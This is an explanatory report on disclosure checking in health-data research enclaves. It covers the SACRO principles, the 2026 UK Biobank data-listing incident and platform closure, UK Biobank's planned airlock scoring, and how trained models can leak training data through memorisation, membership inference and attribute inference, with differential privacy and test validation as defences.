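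This is encouraging for routine outputs, but it is weaker evidence about difficult ones, because comparing the software with human checkers can't reveal a disclosure that both missed. The Grampian staff had to install ACRO in a separate environment, with help from the developers, because their main system restricted the programming language Python, which ACRO depends on. They also wanted ACRO to cover more of the complex analyses that researchers run in R. Elsewhere, most early feedback on the viewer came from live demonstrations, because installing new software inside an enclave is slow.

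In October 2023 the project published its consensus statement, which ONS, OpenSAFELY and Research Data Scotland were among the first to adopt. Its eight principles support automation as a "first look", after which staff still check the output. Every output that may leave an organisation should go through some form of disclosure check. Enclaves should test any system thoroughly on varied data before adopting it, train their staff to use it, and decide for themselves how much risk to accept, including how many human checkers to keep. An enclave could reasonably go from two checkers to one for low-risk outputs.

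SACRO supports keeping people involved because outputs can be complex and their safety often depends on context. Yet it also describes outputs as the least risky of the Five Safes.

The statement also draws on discussions with two public panels. Members liked the idea that automation would reduce human error, but they wanted enclaves to manage the risk of employing fewer checkers, and they asked about bias and the future role of AI. SACRO uses rules that a person can read rather than AI, and it can show which cell failed which test. This partly answers a concern the team found in earlier research, that organisations would rely too heavily on automated decisions nobody could explain.

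### Half a million records for sale

The consensus statement assumes that an enclave's staff already check its outputs and want to do so faster. UK Biobank had no output check in April 2026, when somebody offered its data for sale. The charity holds genetic data, health records and questionnaire answers from about 500,000 volunteers.

UK Biobank's Oversight Committee explained how this came about in a published report (UK Biobank, 2026). From 2012, approved researchers downloaded the data to their own computers and signed an agreement to delete it when their project ended. In 2021 UK Biobank opened a cloud platform where researchers could work on whole genomes without downloading them. In mid-2024 it made the platform the default for everything, and its engineers marked the data files in thousands of existing project workspaces as non-downloadable.

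Researchers still needed to export their results because journals require them. The platform blocked downloads of the files UK Biobank supplied, but it did not check the contents of files that researchers called results. UK Biobank relied instead on training and the terms of its agreement.

UK Biobank, NHS England and the government had already agreed in 2025 to keep family doctors' records off the platform until it had an output check. In February 2026 UK Biobank invited bids to build one. A month later *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), by the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential, described UK Biobank as claiming to run a trusted research environment "seemingly without output checking".

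On 14 April an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to report that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, Alibaba's site for sales between consumers. Over the next few days staff went through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that were already public. Three appeared to offer records on individual participants:

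- One described data on all 500,000 participants, including coded diagnoses. UK Biobank traced it to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The lead researcher there reported that a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login.
- Another led to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, which worked with the China-Japan Union Hospital. The dataset behind the listing turned out to have come from a different project in Shanghai, and nobody has explained how identifiers from the Beijing project appeared in the seller's screenshot.
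- The third led to Tongji Hospital, where a temporary employee had got in through a registered researcher's account.

UK Biobank told the government about the incident on 20 April. At the government's request it shut the whole platform, and a minister announced the incident in the House of Commons on 23 April. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank banned the Second Xiangya, Beijing Chao-Yang, China-Japan Union and Tongji hospitals from further access. The data contained no names, addresses or NHS numbers, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought any. It also knows of no case in 14 years in which someone identified a participant without that person's help. The committee warned that the account of events relied heavily on what the hospitals and lead researchers had said, which UK Biobank had little means of verifying, and that nobody knew who the sellers were or what they wanted.

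The committee's chair wrote that UK Biobank "had not moved quickly enough" in policing how researchers used the data, and apologised. The committee made nine recommendations. The most relevant one here is an airlock that stops participants' records leaving the platform, operated by hand at first and automatically later. Others include:

- a review of how researchers get access, and of how well UK Biobank monitors them afterwards
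- a dedicated security team
- audits to confirm that researchers have deleted the data they downloaded in earlier years
- outside research into how easily someone could re-identify participants, on which the committee found little hard evidence

The committee that wrote these findings was close to UK Biobank. Its chair also chairs UK Biobank's audit and risk committee, and its other members sit on UK Biobank's access, ethics or information governance committees, although an independent risk expert advised them. They were still fairly blunt about the delays in telling participants and in building the check.

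The committee was too optimistic in expecting that an incident like this "should no longer be possible" once UK Biobank has an output check, whether manual or automatic. A check would very probably have stopped a plain table with a row for each of 500,000 participants. OpenSAFELY's limit of 5,000 rows would block it before anyone reviewed it. But inspection can miss deliberate concealment, and output checkers have mostly trained to catch honest mistakes. A new airlock also can't protect copies that are already outside. The Second Xiangya project had been running for years and had downloaded data to its own computers before the rules changed.

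Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, concludes from the incident that reviewing researchers before they get access is not enough and that oversight has to continue for as long as they use the data. UK Biobank had approved the projects at Second Xiangya and Tongji, but the hospitals say the people who took the data were not on those projects, so better vetting of the applicants would have made little difference. Output checking is one form of continuing oversight, and monitoring who uses each account is another.

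### A score for the file and a score for the researcher

UK Biobank had designed its automatic check before the incident. Its February 2026 invitation to bidders, *"Airlock" Output Checking System OCS Decision Engine Development Partner*, describes a two-part system estimated to cost £2 million before tax over an initial three years.

The "Data Trust Engine" uses readable rules and adjustable thresholds to look for sensitive information in each file a researcher wants to take out, and scores the file for how disclosive it is. The "Researcher Behaviour Engine" gives the researcher a confidence score based on their credibility within UK Biobank's systems. Together the two scores produce a rating of red (fail), amber (unclear) or green (pass). The researcher's score also determines how people review the amber files.

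UK Biobank justified this mainly by the volume of research. Researchers had published more than 20,000 papers using its data, 5,000 of them in the past year, and it called manual checking "neither desirable nor feasible" at that scale. It also argued that manual checks are costly and still miss problems.

A rough calculation makes the claim about volume look plausible, but not compelling. If each paper needed five requests, and two checkers spent half an hour each on every request, 5,000 papers would take 25,000 hours of checking a year, or about 15 full-time staff. That would be a big expense for a charity, but a feasible one. File size is a harder problem. A genetic study can produce results for hundreds of thousands of variants, too many for anyone to usefully read line by line, so checking them requires some software, whoever makes the final decision.

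The design automates more than SACRO, in which a person decides on every output. UK Biobank's invitation mentions human review only for amber files, so a green file would apparently leave without anyone looking at it. People who worry about overreliance on automation object to this, and SACRO calls removing human oversight "neither feasible nor desirable". UK Biobank replies that human checking isn't feasible at its scale.

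How much this matters depends on what the software has to decide. The April incident raised a largely mechanical question, which is whether a file contains a row for each participant. A program can answer that quickly and consistently, at least when nobody has tried to disguise the file. Whether a zero in a small table reveals something about a group of patients depends on context, and a program that rates such a table green will sometimes be wrong. UK Biobank could manage this risk by allowing green ratings only for types of output that are nearly always safe, and by having people check a random sample of green files to see how often the software errs.

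The researcher's score is more unusual and harder to defend. A table that reveals someone's diagnosis does so whoever made it, so a good reputation should not make a disclosive file easier to release. Reputation is more relevant to dishonesty. A checker with limited time might sensibly look harder at files from a new account that suddenly starts exporting large amounts. But two of the three April listings involved people who, according to their institutions, were using somebody else's login. A score based on the account holder's record would have described the wrong person, and a long, clean record could even have made the export look safer. The score would help in such cases only if it reflected current activity on the account, such as a login from a new place or an unusual pattern of work.

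When judging bids, UK Biobank planned to give 25% of the marks for the quality of the file-checking engine and 10% for the quality of the researcher-scoring engine.

### The reopening

In its June report, the Oversight Committee said the platform would stay shut until UK Biobank had an output check. UK Biobank changed that plan over the summer. *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026), a message to researchers from its chief executive, Rory Collins, announced a phased reopening from September in which they could analyse data but not download any results. A manual check with limited capacity would follow later in the year, and an automatic one by early 2027. This order is sensible if the aim is to protect participants, since blocking all downloads is easy, but it is less useful to researchers who have to submit results to a journal. UK Biobank extended every project by six months to make up for the closure.

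UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* listed three conditions that would determine the date: outside experts had to confirm that the platform was secure, the government bodies that supply health records also had to be satisfied, and each project and institution had to be up to date with its training, annual reports and data deletion. In mid-September, researchers were still posting under Collins's message to ask when they could regain access, and the platform did not reopen that month.

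On 22 October Collins announced that an independent security firm had cleared the platform. UK Biobank was then waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control national health data, after which it would contact the lead researchers and bring them back in stages. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news report of 13 November, described the same position. On 26 November the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invited researchers to a briefing on the "staged reopening" and on what they will be able to take off the platform. The briefing, with a speaker from UK Biobank, is on 16 December 2026, eight months after the platform closed. Neither Caixin nor the university reported that researchers were using the platform again or could download results.

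## Trained models as outputs and how they reveal their training data

A hospital can't use a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate if the model has to stay in the enclave where a researcher trained it. Researchers therefore ask to take models out, as they do with tables. Most of the tests in the previous sections don't work on models.

### Why a checker can't read a model like a table

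A trained model, like a regression, consists of numbers fitted to many people at once, and checkers usually treat regressions as safe. Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues (2023) take this comparison seriously in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* but find important differences. A very large regression might have a hundred coefficients, while a model can have millions of weights, usually in a binary file that nobody can read. A regression also typically describes a relationship across a population, such as whether tall people are better at basketball, whereas researchers build most models to be right about individuals.

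A neural network with a million weights trained on data from 20,000 patients would fail the residual degrees of freedom test for regressions by a huge margin. The usual argument for releasing a regression therefore doesn't apply to the network, although failing the test doesn't prove that the network reveals anyone's data.

According to *Disclosure control of machine learning models from trusted research environments (TRE)* (Mansouri-Benssassi, Rogers and colleagues, 2023), a model file contains the architecture and weights, and may also hold variable names, the state of the training process (so that someone can resume training later) and, for some kinds of model, training records. A checker can't inspect the weights cell by cell, so often the only way to find a leak is to run the model and look at how it behaves.

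Ritchie and his co-authors also take the risk of someone smuggling data out more seriously with trained models than with ordinary statistics. A medical image is valuable as a whole, and someone could hide one among millions of weights.

### Models that contain training records

Some models include their training data by design. A nearest-neighbours model makes a prediction about a new patient by finding the most similar patients in its training data, perhaps five, and reporting what happened to the majority. It has to store the training records to do this, so releasing the model means releasing the dataset.

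A support vector machine draws a boundary between two groups, such as patients who survived and patients who died. The position of the boundary depends only on the records nearest to it, called support vectors. Simple versions can be reduced to one weight per variable, but more flexible ones must store the support vectors to make predictions. Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues point out that a researcher could easily export such a model without knowing that it contains patients' records.

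GRAIMATTER illustrates this with a model that predicts whether patients will survive a hospital admission. In the example, checkers notice that the model file contains some of the patients' records and refuse to release it, so the researchers have to find another method. This kind of leak is relatively easy to prevent because it depends on the type of model, which a checker can look up.

### Overfitting and memorised text

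Other models do not store records but can still overfit, which means they learn the peculiarities of their training data instead of patterns that hold for new cases.

This is easiest to see in a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of questions, such as whether they are over 80 and whether they have diabetes. If the researcher lets the tree keep splitting, some of the final groups (called leaves) will contain one person, and the tree is then equivalent to a table with counts of 1. A patient checker could count the people in every leaf of one tree. But a random forest combines many trees, and GRAIMATTER warns that the overlap between leaves of different trees can single someone out. A neural network has no leaves to count, but if it is overfitted, its predictions tend to be more confident for the people it was trained on than for anyone else.

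Language models can also memorise text. They are trained to predict the next word in a passage, and if a passage is repeated often or is very distinctive, they may learn to reproduce it exactly. Someone who types the opening of a clinical letter might then get the rest of it, including a name that the enclave's staff had failed to remove. The same can happen with models trained to predict the next letter in DNA or protein sequences. A checker can test for this by entering the beginnings of training passages and counting how often the model completes them exactly.

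Avoiding overfitting does not fully prevent memorisation. Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues cite research in which GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had memorised sensitive text without being overfitted. This can happen when a model performs, on average, about as well on new text as on its training text but still reproduces a few passages from the training text.

It is less clear how enclaves should treat an approximate copy, because they have no agreed rule for how close a copy has to be before it counts as disclosure. Ritchie and his co-authors show an image that researchers reconstructed from a model, which resembles the original without matching it. A clinician who had treated a patient with an unusual tumour might recognise a scan from a copy like this.

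### Testing whether someone was in the training data

Most tests of trained models use membership inference, an attempt to tell whether a given record was in the training data. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes this as the most general kind of leak and treats recovering part or all of a record as a stronger attack.

Membership can be sensitive in itself, as with the genetic frequencies, although the attacker must already know a good deal about the person. In another GRAIMATTER example, researchers build a model to help drug users at risk of insolvency. An employment agency uses the model to work out that a job applicant was in the training data, and turns the applicant down.

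The simplest test flags a record as training data if the model gives the right answer for it with high confidence. However, some records are easy to get right. A model will predict that a healthy 20-year-old will survive a minor operation, whether or not it was trained on that patient. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tried this test on a model that classifies small photographs. The test was right about 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time, worse than chance, on the 1% of photographs it rated most likely to be training data.

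They developed the likelihood-ratio attack, which most current testing builds on or compares itself with. It allows for how easy each record is:

1. The attacker gathers data similar to the training data and trains many models of the same kind, known as shadow models. About half of them learn from the target person's record and the rest do not.
2. The attacker runs the record through every shadow model and notes each one's confidence, p, in the correct answer. Converting p to log(p / (1 − p)) gives scores that roughly follow a bell curve.
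3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the scores from models that learned from the record, and another to the scores from models that did not.
4. The attacker runs the record through the released model and calculates

   Λ = (likelihood of this score if the model learned from the record) / (likelihood of this score if it did not)

5. If Λ is above a chosen threshold, the attacker flags the person as a member of the training data. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more members.

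Suppose the shadow models that learned from a patient's record have an average score of 4 (a confidence of about 98%), the others have an average of 2 (about 88%), and both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1. The released model is 99% confident, which is a score of about 4.6. This score is about 24 times as likely if the model learned from the patient's record as if it did not. For the healthy 20-year-old, all the shadow models might be about 99% confident. The ratio would then be close to 1, and the attacker would learn almost nothing.

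When Carlini and colleagues allowed very few false positives, their attack identified about ten times as many records from the training data as earlier attacks did. The attack needs only the model's outputs, and access to the weights helps little.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose a checker has 1,000 records that a researcher used for training and 1,000 similar records that the researcher never had. The checker runs two different tests on the model:

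| | Training records flagged | Other records flagged | Overall accuracy | Flagged records that were in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 50 of 1,000 | 1 of 1,000 | 52% | 98% |
| Test B | 525 of 1,000 | 476 of 1,000 | 52% | 52% |

Test A is correct about the 50 training records it flags and the 999 other records it does not flag, which makes 1,049 out of 2,000, or about 52%. Test B has exactly the same accuracy. A checker who saw only that figure might conclude that the model reveals almost nothing, since guessing would score 50%. But 50 of the 51 people Test A flags were in the training data, so an attacker could be almost certain about each of them, whereas Test B gives an attacker almost no information about anyone.

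Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how many training records an attack correctly identifies at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. This measure suits enclaves, which already judge a table by its most revealing cell rather than its average one.

The figure of 98% depends on half the candidates being members, which is rarely true outside a test. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, use a formula that allows for this:

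share of flagged people who are members = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of candidates who are members, T is the share of members that the test flags, and F is the share of non-members that it flags. In Test A, T is 5% and F is 0.1%. If 1,000 of 100,000 candidates were in the training data, the test would flag 50 members and 99 non-members, so only about a third of the flagged candidates would be members.

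A checker therefore also has to consider how many people an attacker would be choosing between. Someone trying to find cancer patients in a whole city would be wrong about most of the people they flagged. A colleague who already suspects that a particular person was treated at a certain hospital starts with a much higher π.

### How well the attack works on better-trained models

Jebreel and Sánchez argue that earlier studies exaggerated the danger by attacking badly overfitted models. They repeated the attack on image classifiers trained with standard methods for preventing overfitting, such as altering the images slightly during training. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it found 10.3% of the members for an overfitted model, 2.7% for a model trained with these methods, and 0.5% for one that also started from an existing model. Accuracy on new images was 93.6% for the first model and 97.0%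 for the last, so at least in this case, the researcher didn't have to give up accuracy for privacy.

The attack was also less reliable when the attacker set the threshold using only shadow models, as a real outsider would have to. For the model trained to avoid overfitting, 91% of flagged records were members when one candidate in ten was a member, and 67% were when one in a hundred was. Repeating the attack with newly trained models often flagged different people, so deleting the flagged patients' records and retraining may not solve the problem.

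For language models, the main obstacle is the computation needed to train many shadow models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models, with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They measured success by the chance that the attack ranks a random training passage above a random passage from outside the training data, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. With typical training, in which the model sees each passage once, the results ranged from about 0.55 to 0.70. Larger models were not consistently more vulnerable.

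Training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the score from 0.62 to 0.74. A researcher in an enclave who trains a language model on a few thousand clinical letters will probably go over them several times, so the weak results for single-pass training are not very reassuring in that case. The largest model tested was also far smaller than today's leading ones.

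Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily the attack identified a passage as training data and how easily someone could extract its text from the model. A checker worried about memorised text therefore has to test for it separately.

### Inferring a missing fact about someone

In attribute inference, the attacker knows most of a person's record and uses the model to infer the rest. GRAIMATTER describes a model trained on hospital data that includes a member of parliament's record. The attacker knows from public sources that the politician is 62, smokes, and has diabetes and asthma. By trying different values for the missing details and checking the model's output for each, the attacker concludes that the politician is probably overweight, with slightly raised blood pressure.

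Being able to guess facts about a person from a model isn't necessarily a leak. Any useful medical model captures relationships between age, smoking, weight and disease, and someone could use those to reasonably guess facts about a person whose record the researcher never had. The test has to show whether the model makes it easier to guess facts about its training subjects than about other people.

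SACRO-ML, the SACRO team's tools for testing models, does this by comparing the two groups. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) explains the method. The software removes one value from a record, tries every possible replacement, and finds which makes the model most confident. It makes a guess only if one value or a single range of values stands out. It then divides the share of training records guessed correctly by the share of other records guessed correctly. A ratio above 1 counts as a leak. For example, if the software correctly guesses blood pressure for 12% of training records and 4% of others, the ratio is 3.

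The enclave still has to decide which facts are sensitive. A ratio of 3 for HIV status matters much more than the same ratio for the day of the week a patient was admitted.

### What enclaves did, and what GRAIMATTER recommended

*Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments* (Kavianpour, Sutherland and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 22 people who run enclaves, out of 73 contacted. Five allowed researchers to export AI models, eight prohibited it, and five would consider it in future. Nine said that checking algorithms and software was very hard because someone could hide individual records in the files. None thought software could yet replace people in checking exports.

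Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues, who count 14 British and 6 foreign enclaves in the survey, concluded that none had mature processes or tools for checking models and that the enclaves' manual checks were probably inadequate. The survey is more than four years old, and operators who agreed to a two-hour interview may not be typical.

GRAIMATTER responded in 2022 with 13 main recommendations, which follow a project from application to release:

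- Before the project starts, the enclave trains its staff, the researchers and the approval committees. It agrees with the researchers how it will control the risk and who will pay for this. It also holds back some of the data, because a membership test needs records that the model has never seen.
- During training, researchers avoid models that store records, or protect them with methods such as differential privacy. The same advice applies to models with so many weights that they might memorise data.
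- Before release, staff run the model on the held-back data to confirm that it performs as expected. They read the training code, check the file type, and make sure that the file is much smaller than the training data. They then attack the model themselves, and do not judge the results by averages alone.
- After release, a public register records the model, and its licence forbids users from trying to extract personal data.

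If a model can't pass these checks, the enclave can keep it on a secure server and limit who may query it and how often. People can then use a model that still contains personal data, but other scientists can't inspect it.

GRAIMATTER did not expect any enclave to adopt every measure. Its literature search found no case of a data breach through a trained model, which it attributed to how new the practice was. The work of checking models may also be manageable. Ritchie and his co-authors observe that a researcher who produces hundreds of regressions may want to release only one model, so an enclave has time to examine it closely.

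The recommendations have a large gap, however, because they assume that the researcher trains the model entirely on data inside the enclave. They don't cover a model trained elsewhere and then adapted on the enclave's data, or what an attacker could learn by comparing the two versions.

### From settings to report in SACRO-ML

SACRO-ML automates much of this process. It starts before training because a researcher can otherwise spend days on a model that the enclave will never release.

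As with ACRO, the enclave sets its limits in a file and the researcher works with modified versions of the usual commands. One limit is the minimum number of people in each leaf of a decision tree. In scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, the default minimum is 1, so a researcher who keeps the default settings can produce a tree that describes individuals. The modified command warns about risky settings and, for some kinds of model, applies differential privacy. *SACRO* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the version for neural networks also removes the saved training state from the model file.

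When the researcher asks to release the model, the software checks whether anyone has changed the settings since training. It can then run the likelihood-ratio attack, the attribute test, and a "worst-case" membership attack, which is trained on the model's actual answers for records known to be in or out of the training data. No outsider would have this advantage, but Smith and his co-authors include the attack because somebody may invent a better one after the model is released.

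The results go into a report for the checker, who decides. Enclaves can also run the attacks on saved predictions alone, which helps when a researcher used another programming language or didn't use the modified commands.

### Predicting risk without running the attack

The likelihood-ratio attack takes a lot of computation because each test requires dozens or hundreds of extra models. In *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, Preen and Smith (2025) examined how well an enclave could predict the attack's result with less computation. They studied decision trees, random forests and XGBoost, a popular method that builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the last. Their six datasets were mostly medical and included records of 1,776 intensive care patients and a liver study of 583 people. For each of about 73,600 combinations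 of dataset, method and settings, they randomly divided the data ten times and ran the attack with 100 shadow models.

Settings that were risky on one dataset tended to be risky on the others. The average agreement between two datasets' risk rankings of the settings was 0.64 for decision trees, 0.72 for random forests and 0.67 for XGBoost, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

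Preen and Smith then used the intensive care data to derive simple rules for spotting the riskiest 20% of settings. One rule flags any decision tree that can grow more than seven levels deep, split groups of 15 or fewer records, and end in leaves of seven or fewer records. On the five other datasets, the rules were right on average for 91% of decision tree settings, 95% for random forests and 94% for XGBoost.

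A rule that called every setting low-risk would be right 80% of the time, so these figures are less impressive than they look. The rules' performance on high-risk settings is more informative. They caught 78% to 98% of those settings, depending on the dataset and method, and 68% to 92% of the settings they flagged were high-risk. The rules are still useful, given that applying them takes no computing time. Avoiding the flagged settings usually caused little or no loss of model accuracy, so an enclave could reasonably ask researchers to justify using them.

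But "high-risk" here only means riskier than other settings on the same data. If every model trained on a small, unusual group of patients is dangerous, 80% of them will still count as low-risk.

The second quick check examines the finished model, using tests adapted from those for tables and regressions. It tests whether the model has too many adjustable values for the number of records, whether too few people share the same prediction, and whether the model gives anyone a near-zero probability of some outcome, which corresponds to a zero in a table. Nearly all the models that failed the combined check were vulnerable to the attack, but so were many that passed. An enclave can therefore use the check to reject a model but not to declare one safe.

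The attack results are uncertain because most of these datasets are small. With a few hundred non-members, a false alarm rate of 0.1% corresponds to less than one person. Preen and Smith found that, at a low false alarm rate, the attack did significantly better than random guessing in only 451 of the 73,600 combinations, and in 97 at an even lower rate. A different measure, which compares the records that the attack scored as most and least likely to be members, was nearly always significant.

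They suggest doing the least demanding checks first. The enclave would rule out the riskiest settings before training, reject models that fail the structural check, and run the full attack on the rest.

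## What evidence shows that a model is safe to release

An enclave that attacks a model and finds nothing still has to decide what that result proves. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) grew out of a reply to a European consultation on anonymisation by researchers at RISE, a Swedish research institute. It divides the evidence about a model into formal, empirical and indirect. All three kinds concern leakage, which the paper uses to mean how far a release depends on any one person's data.

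| Evidence | Example | What it establishes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Training with differential privacy | Leakage stays below a proved limit, whatever attack anyone tries | Accuracy and computing time |
| Empirical | A membership inference or text extraction attack | Success points to leakage, but failure means only that this attack found none | Computing time, and access to the original data |
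| Indirect | Documents on how the researcher built the model | Grounds for a judgement, with no measurement or limit | Very little |

### A proved limit

Differential privacy is a property of the process that turns data into a release, such as calculating a table or training a model. The process must include some randomness, usually added noise, so that the same data could have produced many different outputs. A process A is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set S of possible outputs,

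P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If D includes the person's data and D′ does not, P[A(D) ∈ S] is the probability of getting an output in S with that data, and P[A(D′) ∈ S] is the probability without it. The number ε (epsilon) limits how far apart the two probabilities can be. If ε and δ are both 0, the probabilities are equal and the output depends on nobody's data. If ε is 1, one probability can be at most e (about 2.7) times the other. The number δ (delta) is the probability that this limit fails, possibly completely, so practitioners set it very low.

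This formula also limits membership inference. Let S be all the models that would lead an attacker to flag a particular person. The probability on the left is then the true positive rate, T, and the one on the right is the false positive rate, F:

T ≤ e^ε × F + δ

Suppose the attacker accepts a false positive rate of 0.1%, and δ is small enough to ignore. With ε = 1, the attacker can identify at most 2.718 × 0.1%, or about 0.27%, of the people in the training data. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981 and the formula gives 298%, which is no limit at all. (Applying the definition to the models that would *not* lead the attacker to flag the person gives a limit of 99.97%.)

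| ε | Most members an attacker can identify at a 0.1% false positive rate | Highest an attacker's belief that someone took part can rise, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 15% | 60% |
| 8 | Almost 100% | 97% |

The limit holds for every attack, including those not yet invented, whatever else the attacker knows. It still holds after someone copies the model or trains it further on other data. It does not prevent conclusions about people in general, such as that smokers get more lung disease.

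The value of ε means little unless the reader knows what counts as one person's data. If the guarantee covers one clinical letter at a time and a patient has five letters in the training data, that patient's ε may be five times the stated figure. The ε values of separate releases from the same data also add up.

Nobody has settled how small ε should be. Brännvall and colleagues cite guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, that an ε of 0.1 generally gives strong protection and that values below 1 are considered reasonable. Many real systems have used values between 1 and 20, and NIST warns that the upper end of that range may not protect anyone in practice. Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has set a value.

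### What private training costs

In ordinary training, the software works out how a batch of examples should change the weights and applies the average change. In private training, it works out a separate change for each example, shrinks any that exceeds a fixed size, adds random noise to the total, and then updates the weights. The size limit keeps any one example from moving the weights far, and the noise hides most of the effect it still has. According to *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026), handling each example separately takes far more memory and time than ordinary training. The noise also makes the model less accurate.

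Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights, this way from the start, with ε of at most 2 for each passage of 1,024 tokens (fragments of words). *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) compares it with Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy. VaultGemma scored 52% on a set of easy science questions, against 71% for Gemma 3, and 11% on a trivia quiz, against 40%. Sinha and colleagues judged it about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. Some of the gap may be due to VaultGemma's older training recipe rather than to privacy. When the researchers gave VaultGemma the openings of about a million training passages, they detected no memorised text, whereas every non-private Gemma model had memorised some.

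Researchers in enclaves more often fine-tune an existing model, and how much performance they lose by doing so privately varies widely by task. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned small models with ε between 3 and 8. One model's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 87% to about 79%. The loss was larger on hospital data in *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (Dufour and Duncan, 2025), which trained models to assign diagnostic codes to discharge summaries. With ε of 4 or 6, the best method recovered at most 63% of the non-private performance, and a hospital might well decide that such a model isn't worth using.

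Private fine-tuning also protects only the data used for fine-tuning. Anything that the base model had already memorised stays in it.

These drawbacks lead researchers to choose a larger ε, for which the proved limit on leakage is too loose to be very informative. The actual leakage may still be far below the limit. Noor and colleagues put email addresses and phone numbers into the fine-tuning data, each between 1 and 50 times, and then prompted the models with the text that immediately preceded them. After ordinary fine-tuning, two of the four models reproduced at least half of the details that had appeared 10 times. After private fine-tuning with ε = 5, none of the models reproduced any, even those that had appeared 50 times. The formal guarantee covers one example, so it provides almost no assurance for a detail that appears in 50. Either the noise protected people much better than anyone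 can prove, or a stronger attack would have extracted some of the details.

### Why a failed attack may prove little

Brännvall and colleagues calculate how much a typical membership test could miss. Suppose the test wrongly flags one record in 1,000, and a checker runs it on 1,000 training records. Even if the model leaks nothing, the checker should expect one flag. Chance alone produces three or more flags 8% of the time and four or more 1.9% of the time. At the usual 5% significance level, the checker therefore needs at least four flags to conclude that the model leaks.

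About 0.67% of the training records, or roughly seven people, must be exposed for a 95% chance of seeing four flags. This is the test's detection limit if the attack catches every exposed record. The limit rises to 13 or 14 people if the attack catches only half of them, and to about 68 if it catches a tenth.

A larger test can detect leakage when a smaller share of records is exposed, but that share may represent more people. With 100,000 training records, the smallest detectable share falls to 0.036%, or 36 people, so a report of "no leakage found" is compatible with dozens of exposed patients.

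The attack used to test a model may also be weaker than one a real attacker would use. In one experiment that Brännvall and colleagues cite, an attack on a fine-tuned language model identified 18.9% of the training records at a 1% false positive rate when the attacker had a comparison model trained on data from the same source. It identified only 4.9% when the comparison data was similar but came from elsewhere. In another case, an attack identified 4% of the records in a dataset at a 0.1% false positive rate but identified the most exposed record 99.9% of the time.

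Tests can also overstate leakage. A membership test works only if the held-back records are otherwise like the training records. In eight published collections of training and held-back records, the two groups differed enough that a method that never examined the model told them apart better than the attacks being evaluated. An enclave can avoid this by choosing the held-back records at random before training.

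### Checking the test itself

Laboratories that measure contamination must first show what their methods can detect. Under EU rules on residues in food-producing animals, a screening method may wrongly pass at most 5% of the samples it should catch. Brännvall and colleagues want the same for privacy tests. Before anyone relies on a test, its developers would use cases with a known amount of leakage to establish its detection limit, its uncertainty and its bias (whether it tends to overstate or understate the risk).

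Researchers who test a measure of leakage have to build cases where the leakage is known, because nobody knows the true leakage of an ordinary model. The paper on Anonymeter, a tool for testing artificial datasets, used releases in which a known share of the records were exact copies of real ones. The reported risk should rise with the share of copies and be close to zero when there are none. It mostly did, but one of the tool's three attacks failed this check on two datasets.

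For a trained model, the checker can add artificial records, known as canaries, to the training data. These should be at least as exposed as the most vulnerable real records. After training, the checker counts how many canaries the test finds. If the test misses most of them, its failure to find real patients is weak evidence of safety. If it finds half, the checker can use that rate to calculate the detection limit as a number of people. This assumes that the test finds the records of the most at-risk patients about as often as it finds canaries, which may not be true.

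Canaries can also reveal mistakes in private training. If an attack finds more leakage than the proved limit allows, there is an error in the software or the calculation. If there is no such error, the true leakage lies between what the attack found and the proved limit.

A test validated on one model may not work on another, because an attack's success depends on the data, the type of model and how the researcher trained it. Preen and Smith found that risky settings were mostly the same across their datasets, which is mildly encouraging, but this finding applies only to tree-based models.

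Brännvall and colleagues also recommend fixing the attacks and the pass mark before the test, and having someone independent of the release decision run it. The checker could then compare the pass mark with the highest leakage consistent with the result. In the example above, a single flag looks like chance, but up to 0.37% of the records could still be exposed, even if the attack were perfect. All of this is a proposal, which they did not try out on test methods in the paper. They know of no shared collection of test cases and no body with a mandate to approve tests.

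### What the training documents can show

Indirect evidence is better at showing that a model is unsafe than that it is safe. Overfitting is a warning sign, but a model can expose a few unusual people even if it is not overfitted and its developers followed many good practices. Findata, Finland's health data authority, collects this kind of information in a questionnaire before a model can leave the enclave.

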